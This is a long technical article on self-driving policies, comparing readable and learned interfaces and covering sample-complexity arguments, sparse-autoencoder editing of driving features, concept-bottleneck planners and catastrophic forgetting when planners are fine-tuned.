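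A driving policy can even perform better with a readable interface between its parts than with a latent one. DrivoR has one part that generates candidate paths and another that scores them. In one version, the scorer received the generator's latent vectors, and training signals flowed from the scorer back into the generator. In the other, the scorer received only the finished paths, as positions and headings that anyone could plot, and no training signal flowed back. The first version had a PDMS of 86.8 and the second 90.0. The experiment changed the scorer's input and the training signal together, so it doesn't show which change helped.

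### Errors that pass from stage to stage

Splitting a driving system into parts makes errors add up along a chain, but parts that check the same thing can compensate for each other's errors. If perception, prediction and planning each fail in 1 of 1,000 situations, and any failure ruins the plan, the chain fails in about 3 of 1,000. Suppose instead that a camera, a radar and a lidar each miss a van in 1 of 1,000 situations, and the car overlooks it only if all three do. If their failures are independent, this happens once in a billion situations.

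Fixed interfaces make a modular system perform worse if they pass on a best guess without its uncertainty. If the perception module assigns a 60% probability to a shape being a pedestrian but outputs only "pedestrian" or nothing, the planner can't slow down slightly as a precaution. Elluswamy said that carrying uncertainty through a whole modular system is possible in theory but doesn't work very well in practice. End-to-end training adjusts later parts of the system to the reliability of earlier ones, but the later parts then depend on errors that an engineer may want to fix.

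A planner can make bad plans even from perfect data, so perception errors aren't always the main weakness of a chain. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true position of everything, scores 89.1 on NAVSIM's standard test set. DrivoR scores 93.1 from camera images, although it has an advantage because it learned to predict the benchmark's own scores.

### Who labels the data

A network can only learn to draw boxes around pedestrians from data in which the pedestrians have already been located. *Driving on Registers* lists avoiding the expense of this labelling as one advantage of planners that work without 3D boxes. But DrivoR learns from the benchmark's scores for its candidate paths, and the benchmark needs the positions of the other cars to calculate a collision score. So although DrivoR doesn't need boxes as training targets, it still depends on recordings in which people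 or software have located the road users.

A simulator can provide labels without human labellers because it already has the position of every object. DrivoR's Navhard score rose from 48.3 to 54.6 after the addition of 134,000 simulated scenes with example plans from PDM-Closed.

Companies also label real recordings automatically. Mobileye trains its perception on labels that an offline system produces without manual labelling, and Waymo uses automatic labelling to sort the driving data it retrains on. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla bought 2,000 lidars for automatic labelling too. Neither Mobileye nor Waymo gives a price, but if machines do most of the labelling, the need for large numbers of human labellers is a much weaker argument against readable outputs.

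Automatic labelling has its own risks. Tesla's developers had to remove recordings of drivers who rolled through stop signs so that the policy wouldn't learn to do the same. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that end-to-end training moves hand-written "glue code" and its bugs from the driving software to the software that selects the data, where they may be harder to find.

### Computing time in the car

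The readable parts of a driving system often need little computation compared with the network that processes the images. GTRS, a scoring planner from the previous generation with a large image network, takes 400 milliseconds per decision, while DrivoR takes 110 milliseconds on the same type of processor. Both systems produce readable scores for their candidate paths, so DrivoR is faster because of its smaller image network and its compression, not because it gives up readability.

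Zhang and colleagues used perception mainly during training. In segmentation guidance, an existing network labels every part of the image, and DrivoR learns to suppress features associated with the background. In detection guidance, DrivoR learns to represent two scenes similarly if they have a similar layout of detected objects, route and path. The guidance networks don't run in the car. The table shows their cost for a version of DrivoR with one camera.

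| Version | Time per decision | Decisions per second | Training time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perception guidance | 34.1 ms | 29.3 | 17.0 |
| Segmentation guidance | 34.9 ms | 28.7 | 17.9 |
| Detection guidance | 34.1 ms | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Both | 35.0 ms | 28.6 | 17.9 |

A car that displays or checks readable maps while driving must also compute them. Specialised hardware can make this fast. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) reports that its in-car chip runs networks that label every pixel at more than 1,000 frames per second. Ten cameras recording 30 frames per second would produce 300 frames per second in total, although the chip also has to run other tasks.

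Written reasoning is slower to produce than other readable representations, because a language model generates it one piece at a time. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and uses a faster network for immediate reactions. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network can reason in words when needed, but that doing so all the time would cause too much delay.

He also raised the problem of predictable timing. In conventional software, the amount of work can depend on the scene. For example, a planner that checks every detected object in turn takes longer at a crowded junction than on an empty road. A single network does about the same amount of calculation for every input, which is an advantage in a system that has to react on time. A network with a fixed number of readable outputs has the same advantage.

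### The case for fewer interfaces

Tesla's main argument is that human values are hard to write as code, which is a different problem from these four costs. Elluswamy gave the example of a car braking for an obstacle. It can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right choice depends on speed and situation. In another example, a deep puddle blocks the lane, and the car avoids it by using the empty oncoming lane. A hand-written planner would need one penalty for driving through puddles and another for entering the oncoming lane, and the two would have to balance correctly on every road. Teslarati quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems" and arguing that a network can learn human values from human driving.

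This argument applies more to hand-written cost functions than to readable perception. A planner could receive a readable map showing the puddle and the empty lane, then learn from human drivers how to weigh them, much as the Neural Motion Planner learns its cost maps.

Tesla also keeps readable outputs. According to Elluswamy, the same network can produce occupied space, objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and plain-language explanations, which developers use for debugging. He said that only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary". The part that chooses the action may not use what the readable outputs show, so his claim that they give some guarantee of the system's safety is too strong.

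In a later talk, transcribed as *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said that "artificial bottlenecks" give modular systems a low performance ceiling. He also argued that one large network can learn from all kinds of situations at once and so avoid the problem that "if you fix one thing, something else breaks". More capacity may well reduce such side effects, but the situations still share weights, and he gave no figures on how often Tesla's updates break something. He acknowledged that developers still need good tests to catch these faults before release.

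Wayve makes the related claim that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Understanding AI reports that its founders set out in 2017 to replace the classical division of driving into largely hand-engineered components. Elluswamy said that Tesla's first software release in China had no Chinese driving in its training data. Neither claim comes with a comparison against a modular system, and Understanding AI considers Waymo's system perfectly capable of moving to new cities too.

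Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov said that a monolithic model is "very easy to get started" with but "wildly inadequate" for safe, full autonomy at scale. His main concerns were delay, accuracy and the difficulty of proving such a system safe. He was talking about designs such as EMMA, a Waymo research model based on Google's Gemini that turns camera images directly into paths and other outputs. EMMA's developers reported that it needs a lot of computation and has poor spatial reasoning.

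Delay and inaccuracy are problems for large language models used as drivers, but smaller single networks, such as DrivoR with its roughly 40 million weights, needn't share them. The difficulty of proof does depend partly on readability, because engineers can test whether Waymo's perception module finds the objects it should. But Waymo's modules also exchange learned vectors, so Dolgov's reply supports dividing a network into parts with known jobs, not restricting the planner to a readable list. His colleague Dragomir Anguelov said there was "no consensus yet" on whether a driving system should be one component or several.

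### How much data each design needs

Mobileye's case for readable interfaces is based on the number of examples needed to train and test a system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that dividing the system into parts with clear meanings can make this number exponentially smaller.

Suppose a car crashes if a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. The probability of this happening in a random frame of video is

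P(crash) = P(danger) × P(miss, given danger)

Suppose a vehicle is in a dangerous position in 1 of 1,000 frames, and the detector misses a vehicle somewhere in 1 of 10,000 frames. If misses are no more likely when a vehicle is in a dangerous position, crashes happen in at most 1 of 10 million frames. Testers who treat the system as a black box need about 30 million frames without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for failure-free miles. Testers who examine the two events separately need only tens of thousands.

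The saving grows with the number of independent conditions. If a crash requires three failures, each with a probability of one in a million, and each becomes at most 1.1 times as likely when the others occur, the upper bound on the crash probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for any fleet to confirm by driving.

The reduction in test data depends entirely on the assumption about dangerous situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider it reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close, so they are easy to see, and because rare vehicle types appear more often at the roadside than directly ahead. But an overturned lorry across the lane is dangerous and hard to recognise for the same reason. If misses were 100 times as likely in dangerous situations, the crash rate would be 1 in 100,000 frames. Checking the assumption would take about 30,000 dangerous frames, which testers would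 have to collect from 30 million frames of ordinary driving, as many as the black-box test needs. Testers can stage or simulate dangerous scenes instead, but they then have to show that these resemble real ones.

The argument also assumes that the system almost never fails when all its parts work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a burst tyre as an example of an exception. But an incomplete interface causes the same kind of failure. If the list has no entry for whether a bird intends to cross, the detector can report every bird correctly and the car can still make the wrong choice. Testing the parts can't reveal how often this happens.

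Today's networks fit these assumptions poorly. Networks that combine camera, lidar and radar data early on have no separate detectors whose failure rates can be multiplied. Errors also tend to occur together, and several modules had usually gone wrong before the simulated Apollo crashes. The argument works best for systems with separate sensors and separate processing, which is how Mobileye describes its own.

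In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz extended part of the argument to end-to-end networks. A tractor at the roadside doesn't affect how the car should drive, so a policy that learns only from driving learns little from it. If the network must also mark every vehicle, it learns to recognise tractors before one appears in its lane. A side output is enough for this benefit, but reducing the amount of testing requires a bottleneck, because a detector's low miss rate can't be used to judge the plan if the planner can ignore the detector.

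Research on multi-step reasoning suggests that "exponentially" may be too strong as a general claim about training. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyses learners that apply the same function repeatedly. The number of examples they need doesn't grow with the number of steps if they see the correct result of every step, and grows at most linearly if they see only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) shows that learning from final answers can still be computationally infeasible, even where each step is easy to learn. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an opposite case, in which the final answer is easier to learn than the steps. These results don't carry over directly to driving systems, which use different functions at each stage, but they show that the advantage of teaching the steps depends on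 the task.

Mobileye has also argued that end-to-end imitation needs too much data for rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, point out that several actions are often correct in ordinary driving, but each recording shows only one. The network keeps adjusting to these arbitrary choices, which adds noise to what it learns from rare cases. If a case has probability p, the useful signal after T training steps grows with pT and the noise with √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal stands out only if

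T ≥ 1 / (d × p²), approximately

A situation ten times as rare therefore needs a hundred times as much training. The calculation uses a small network with one hidden layer and the simplest training method, and according to the paper, it doesn't rule out end-to-end learning. It also doesn't show that the planner needs a readable interface. The noise comes from training targets with several right answers, so adding targets with only one right answer, such as whether a van is present, may help even as side outputs.

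Developers who rely on data alone face a further delay. In an example from *Autonomous decisions*, a million cars drive an hour a day, and 1,000 different faults each occur once in a billion hours of driving. Removing 900 of them would make failures ten times as rare. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years, assuming one discovery a day. But discoveries slow down as fewer faults remain, so it would take more than six years, even if no fix created a new fault.

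In 2024, one could still say that no company had shown that data alone was enough for a safe self-driving car. By June 2026, according to Elluswamy, Tesla was running cars without a driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas. He also said that, over more than ten billion miles, driving with Tesla's software was twice as safe as driving manually. Those miles include trips in customers' cars, where a person can take over, so the comparison doesn't show how safe the network is alone.

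### Do readable designs drive worse?

Published scores can't show how much readable representations affect driving performance, because the systems differ in too many other ways. On NAVSIM's standard test set, UniAD, which passes several readable stages to its planner, scores 83.4. PARA-Drive, whose planner uses none of its readable outputs, scores 84.0, and DrivoR, which has no maps or boxes, scores 93.1. DrivoR's lead may come from its image network rather than from its lack of readable stages. On a validation set, DrivoR scored 70.1 when that network started from random weights and 90.0 when it started from weights trained on a large collection of general images. That difference of 19.9 points is about twice the 9.7-point gap between UniAD and DrivoR on the test set.

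Experiments that change one design choice and keep the rest fixed are more informative, and in several of them the more readable design also drove better. DrivoR, like Hydra-MDP, did better when it predicted the parts of the PDMS separately (90.0) than when it predicted only the total (88.2), probably because the parts are easier to learn. Predicting the parts separately also makes their weights adjustable.

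Perception guidance has had mixed results. Detection guidance raised DrivoR's Navhard score by 1.4 points on average, and segmentation guidance raised the scores of all six policies that Zhang and colleagues tried, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Scores vary by about a point between training runs, so the smaller gains are somewhat uncertain even when averaged over several runs. Detection guidance alone lowered the scores of four policies with an older type of image network. DrivoR's gain also depended on what the guidance described. When the guidance included the road layout and weighted every element equally, DrivoR scored 44.9, below its 46.3 without guidance.

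Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy with an extra objective that makes its internal feature maps respond to different parts of the image. In the CARLA simulator, the driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 and the share of routes completed from 88% to 98%. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. The original policy drove so slowly and hesitantly that it often met the stopping rule by accident. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the new policy scored 70.7 and the researchers' copy of the original scored 58.6. Both had a total running time of about 50 hours.

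The new policy is interpretable only in a weak sense. Its heat maps covered more of the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights that people had marked as relevant, but it has no list or map that an engineer could correct. To fix the problem with stop signs, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn suggest adding a detector that draws boxes around them, which would be a readable output. The size of the gain is uncertain. They averaged five test drives but don't report repeated training, and another team's copy of the original policy scored 48, compared with 58.6 for theirs and the 69 its developers reported.

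Together, these experiments show that readability does not generally make a policy drive worse or react more slowly. Readable scores and perception targets can do little harm, and sometimes they help. But a planner does lose information when it may use only what people chose to describe, as Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye all accept.

To avoid the drawbacks of using only readable representations, many developers also give the planner learned vectors. GM's *Compound AI*, for example, describes a path generator that receives decoded objects and a map along with learned vectors. But this weakens the engineer's control, because the planner may take a pedestrian's position from the vectors even after someone has corrected it on the map. Removing the vectors would make the planner use the correction, but it would also reduce driving quality by an amount that none of these experiments measured.

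## Can engineers read and edit the network's internal features?

To correct a planner that works from learned vectors, engineers would have to know what the numbers in those vectors represent and then change them. Researchers have tried two approaches with driving policies. Some train a second network to split a trained policy's vectors into separate features. Others replace the policy's last layer so that the policy can choose a path using only named concepts.

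### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each number in an activation vector usually contributes to several features, because networks often represent more features than their vectors have numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to separate these features.

It starts from an activation x, a vector of d numbers that the policy computes for a scene. An encoder compares x with m learned directions and gives each one a strength. Top-k selection keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, which produces the sparse code z. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

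x̂ = Dz

The columns of the matrix D are the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the encoder and D to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂ over many stored activations. It doesn't change the policy's weights and requires no labelled data.

The table shows an invented policy whose activations have two numbers. Its autoencoder has three features and keeps one of them (k = 1). Each feature's strength is the dot product of its direction with x = (1.2, 1.6).

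| Feature | Direction | Strength | Code z after top-k selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van approaching | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Red light | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The red light is a better match for x than a van and a pedestrian, though the two raw numbers could be read as the latter. The red light reproduces x exactly, because 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

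Engineers can now edit the code and let the policy continue from the new reconstruction. If they set the red-light feature to zero, which researchers call ablation, the activation becomes (0, 0), and the later layers compute a path as if there were no red light. If they raise it to 4, the activation becomes (2.4, 3.2), and the car may brake harder. Steering means changing features like this while the policy is running.

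The features come without names, so engineers name each one by finding the scenes in recorded driving where it is strongest and looking for what those scenes have in common. If they all show a red light, "red light" is a reasonable guess, but the feature may instead represent a queue of stationary cars.

### Reading the features of GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to GTRS, which computes a vector for each candidate path just before scoring it. The autoencoder they selected has 256 features and keeps 64 of them for each path.

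The network's features include groups for junctions and lane markings, for following other road users and for driving on straight roads. Several features respond to a car ahead but differ in how sensitive they are to its distance, type and colour. Feature 162 responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was highly active because the car could have turned left, but it lowered the score of the path the policy selected, which went straight on. An engineer therefore has to check both whether a feature is active and how it affects the score.

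To measure this contribution, Motzkus and Bernhard set one feature at a time to its average value and recorded how much the output of each of GTRS's scoring heads changed. The "car ahead" features influenced every head. That makes sense for collisions and progress, but the influence of one of these features, number 58, on the traffic-light score looks like another case of causal confusion. It probably arises because a car close in front often means that a junction or traffic light is nearby.

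The finding gives engineers something to test, but it isn't evidence of a driving fault. GTRS's plans already scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. Engineers would need scenes with a red light and no car ahead to see whether the shortcut does any harm.

Reading features can also reveal inputs that a policy doesn't use. In iPAD, another policy that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, removing the rear camera's image left the features unchanged. Developers could drop that camera or change the training so that the policy learns to use it.

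Many features have no clear name, and the set of features depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. With 256 features, the single feature that best matched each of the car's speed, acceleration and driving command had a correlation of 0.85 on average. With 1,024 features, the correlation was only 0.76 to 0.80, because the same information was spread over more features. Two engineers who chose different sizes could therefore get different lists of "concepts" for the same policy.

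### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They found that feature 177 had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and that features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted, nothing zeroed | Three features zeroed |
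|---|---|---|
| EPDMS (overall score) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS without an autoencoder has an EPDMS of 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowers this to 0.496, because its reconstruction isn't perfect. The gain over the original GTRS is therefore 0.069 rather than 0.096.

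It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the particular features Motzkus and Bernhard chose. Inserting the same type of autoencoder without zeroing any features produced scores between 0.418 and 0.552, depending on its size, and the highest of these is above the untouched model's score. The 0.593 is above this range, but they don't report the result of zeroing three randomly chosen features.

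They also don't mention using separate scenes to choose the features and to test the edit. They didn't try all of the roughly 2.8 million ways to pick three features out of 256, but features chosen for their effects on certain scenes will tend to look better on those scenes than on new ones. They could check this by choosing the features on some drives and testing the edit on others.

The edit seems to make the car more cautious in general rather than repair a particular fault. A repair would reduce violations in the scenes with the fault and leave progress elsewhere about the same. Progress fell by about 16%, and a car that covers less ground in four seconds has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative. Developers might get a similar result without an autoencoder by giving less weight to GTRS's progress head, but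 the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

An advantage of feature editing over retraining is that developers can list all the recorded scenes an edit could affect, much as they can when they swap two hand-written rules. Setting a feature to zero can't change the decision in a scene where that feature is already zero for every candidate path. For GTRS the list would probably be long, because a quarter of the features are active for each path and the policy scores thousands of paths per scene.

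### What the features respond to

A feature that seems to represent something in the image may only reflect the car's speed or its route. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested this on a small planner built for the purpose. It scores 50 candidate paths using a single front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The planner combines these inputs into a vector of 384 numbers, which the researchers' autoencoder rewrites as at most 24 active features out of 384.

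They grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes and obtained four groups. From the most active group alone, they could tell the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. The figure was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Two of the groups represent driving straight, one at low speed and one at high speed.

The planner receives the route instruction and the car's past motion as inputs, so the groups show only that the autoencoder keeps this information and separates it well, not that the planner recognises a left turn in the image.

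Gagvani and colleagues ran the planner on 9,000 images to measure how much the image affects the internal features. They combined each image with all three instructions and with two past motions, standing still and driving steadily at about 6 metres per second. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds depended only on the instruction and the past motion. These shares depend on the inputs chosen. If the two past motions had been more alike, the image would probably have accounted for a larger share.

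They also used an image-editing model to change one thing in a photograph while keeping the other inputs the same. From 1,000 scenes, they produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red and 145 with an added pedestrian. In one case, turning the light red strongly shifted a few features and changed the plan from driving on to a full stop.

Paired images are better evidence for a feature's name than the scenes that activate it most strongly, if the edit changes only what it should. Some edits went wrong. In one, the editing model put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars, so a feature that responded to that image might have been responding to the missing cars.

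### From reading to braking

If a feature represents a reason to stop, raising it should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this on the features that had responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited images and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one explained only about 3% of the variation in the other.

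Some features control the car reliably. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where the researchers tried it. But the feature belongs to the group for fast driving on straight roads, so it isn't obviously a "red light" feature. About 28% of its total measured effect was on quantities other than braking, such as the path's curvature. An engineer may therefore find a feature that increases braking without knowing what it represents, or one that responds to red lights but has little effect on braking.

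Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner's choice of path. They trained a small network, called an adapter, to correct the planner's scores without changing the planner. This reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's by 3.44%, or about five centimetres. When the 50 candidate paths were ranked from closest to farthest from the human's, the chosen path's average rank improved from 16.7 to 15.6.

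Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the sparse features. An adapter given the original vector instead of these features achieved 2.74%, and one whose encoder started from random weights achieved 2.86%. The autoencoder's features therefore added about 0.6 percentage points, or less than a centimetre.

All these tests were open-loop. In real driving, if raising a feature makes the car brake, the car's slower motion will then influence the same features. The effect could fade, or it could grow until the car stops in the middle of the road. The tests also can't show whether the five centimetres make the driving better.

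### Making the planner use named concepts

Developers of a Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) choose the concepts before training and make the planner use them, so they don't have to search for names for its features afterwards. Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tried it on a real car. Their latest account is *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026).

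The planner they started with receives a list of objects from a separate perception system. It generates 146 candidate paths and computes a vector for each, and a final layer scores how closely the path resembles human driving. CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new parts:

```
path vector → concept classifier → concept values → new scoring layer → score
```

The concepts include "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". Kenny and colleagues trained one version with eight concepts and another with ten, using up to three million labelled scenarios. They kept everything before the classifier fixed and trained each version to match the concept labels and to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, the driving results differed from the original's by less than 1%.

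The concept values are a bottleneck, so they determine the score, but it is less certain that each value measures the concept it is labelled with. On held-out data, the classifier found 77% of the true cases, but only 23% of its positive answers were right, averaged over the concepts. It recognised slow driving well but barely recognised cyclists.

Training also shapes the concept values to reproduce the original planner's choices, so they may contain information that their labels don't describe. This would explain how the planner can drive as well as before with such inaccurate concepts. An engineer who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80% knows that this value affected the score, but not whether the planner detected a vehicle.

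Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts can be especially useful because they show what the planner hasn't learned. A test on a private track supports this. The car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the display showed "close to cyclist" at below 1%. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. The planner was not set up to receive data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. The safety driver had noticed the low reading and started later tests at lower speeds.

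In another test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. The display showed a peak for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, so the cone was not the cause.

In a third case, the car stopped shortly before a passenger pickup zone, and the display pointed to nearby parked cars instead of the zone. The car drove on once the driver moved it away from them. However, this test used a variant of CW-Net in which the classifier runs alongside the original scoring layer, so its concepts were only a side output.

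Knowing which concept was involved doesn't always tell an engineer how to correct the fault. In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why the planner treats a scene as containing a stopped vehicle. Suppressing that concept might prevent the false braking beside the cone, but the car might then also fail to brake for real stopped vehicles.

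There is little evidence so far that CW-Net helps engineers repair a planner. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, Tomov (2026) writes that the explanation helped researchers resolve the problem at the cone. Neither this account nor the *Nature* article describes the fix or reports whether it changed other behaviour. Tomov also notes that the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". In MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny says only that engineers could use the data "to potentially improve the system".

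### What people learned from the explanations

There is better evidence that CW-Net helps people understand the car. In the 2024 study, 120 online participants rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's wrong first impression of the track events. On a seven-point scale, those who had seen CW-Net's explanations averaged 3.37, compared with 5.46 for those who had seen a generic explanation.

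The *Nature* article reports different studies. In one, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three track events, first without the explanations and then with them. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others understood the car's behaviour better the second time. The study had no comparison group, so some people may have improved only because they saw the recordings and questions twice.

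A larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Of the 99 participants whose answers counted, 51 saw CW-Net's concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. The table gives the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring CW-Net.

| What participants had to judge | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What information the car was using | 1.29 | 0.09 |
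| Why the car acted as it did | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do in a changed situation | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The explanations clearly helped in surprising events. For ordinary events, Kenny and colleagues report no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the difference of −0.51 is not small. Tested on its own, a gap this large between such groups would occur by chance about once in 80 times. The explanations may therefore make people worse at understanding a car that is behaving normally, and a follow-up study should check this.

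In the Las Vegas recordings, a person drove the car for safety reasons while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers selected moments when the human driving resembled the planner's surprising behaviour. Because the displayed concepts hadn't caused the car's actions, the study tested how people use the explanations but not whether the explanations were true.

### Feature editing on other robots

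*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested feature editing in closed loop on two robot-arm policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. The arms performed simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl and putting it down elsewhere.

They found that even a very accurate reconstruction can ruin a policy. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but using its output in place of the originals reduced the success rate from 68% to zero. Small errors apparently built up from one action to the next. For their editing experiments, the researchers therefore added only the difference made by the edit:

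new activation = x + Dz′ − Dz

Here z′ is the edited code. The activation keeps whatever the autoencoder can't reproduce, and stays exactly the same if no feature is changed. The same method should avoid the initial drop from 0.524 to 0.496 in GTRS.

Jin and colleagues then zeroed one feature at a time, comparing random features with features whose activity changed at important moments, such as when the robot grasped an object. The ranges in the table cover four layers of π0.5.

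| Part of the policy | Success without edit | Chosen feature zeroed | Random feature zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer near the output | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision and language | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action generation | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In the part of π0.5 that processes images and language, the chosen features had hardly more effect than random ones. In the part that generates actions, zeroing a single chosen feature could make the robot fail almost every time. In OpenVLA and in π0.5's action part, zeroing features chosen for particular tasks reduced success on other tasks almost as much as on the tasks they were chosen for. If the same is true of a driving policy, a feature found by studying left turns might also be necessary for stopping behind a school bus.

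Amplifying features gave more useful results. In two bowl tasks, amplifying a single feature of π0.5 to 1.5 times its normal strength made the robot lift the bowl higher, by 6.1 centimetres with one feature and 7.2 with another, and all 50 attempts succeeded. But the feature that added 6.1 centimetres came from the random sample, so the method for choosing features had missed one that was useful for controlling the robot.

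Jin and colleagues also tested a physical robot that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in a late layer moved its arm further from the correct chips, but the researchers couldn't reliably control which colour it approached.

These edits scale a feature by the same factor whatever the situation. In a car, extra braking may be right behind a school bus and dangerous on a motorway. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, make the edit depend on the situation. They train a small steering policy by reinforcement learning to choose a multiplier m and an offset c for each of a few selected features at every step:

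z′ = m·z + c

They report that this made a group of drones follow set speeds, fly in formation and avoid cameras, while the original navigation policy's weights stayed fixed.

Das and colleagues present the method as an alternative to retraining, which can make a policy forget earlier abilities and requires developers to validate it again. The method leaves the weights fixed, so switching off the steering policy restores the original driving policy. But editing features also changes how the policy drives, so developers still have to retest it. They would also have to find out when the steering policy, itself a learned network, makes the wrong edit.

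## Can a policy be retrained on its failures without forgetting the rest?

Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on selected data. Unlike feature editing, it changes the policy's weights, so the correction becomes part of the policy. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it learns something new.

### Ways to limit the damage

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight using only the new examples. It gives the policy the most freedom to change but no protection against forgetting.

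Replay mixes stored examples of older situations, such as stopping for a school bus, into the new training data. It protects the policy's behaviour only in situations that the stored examples cover.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't need old examples during the new training. Before the update, developers estimate how strongly the policy's old behaviour depends on each weight. They then add a penalty to the loss for moving the important weights:

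loss = loss on new examples + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for moving a weight with importance 10 is a hundred times as large as for moving one with importance 0.1 by the same distance. If the correction requires changing the important weights, EWC makes that correction harder to learn.

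With an adapter, developers train only a small set of added weights. In a common type called LoRA, the adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to an existing weight matrix:

W_new = W + AB / r

If W has 256 rows and 256 columns, it contains 65,536 numbers. With r = 16, A has 256 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 256 columns, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Developers can remove the adapter and get the old policy back exactly. But while the adapter is on, it affects the network's calculations in every scene, including those unrelated to the fault.

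### Seven updates in a row

Li and colleagues compared several of these methods in the *ContinualDrive* benchmark. They updated two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on recorded human driving from seven types of situation, one type at a time. The table gives the planners' closed-loop scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the last update. Gradient projection removes the part of each update most likely to affect the earlier types.

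| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.832 |

The adapters had less than 2% as many weights as the planners, but their small size alone gave little protection against forgetting. Most of Diffusion Planner's collapse came from a single update on a group of scenes labelled "stationary". This update did about twice as much damage to other situations with adapters as with full fine-tuning, measured by the distance between the planner's plans and the human paths.

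Replay prevented almost all of that damage with 512 stored examples per completed group. It failed when the stationary group came first, because it stored examples only from the updates and had none to replay during the first one. Developers who want to protect what a policy could do before its first update would therefore need to keep examples from its original training too.

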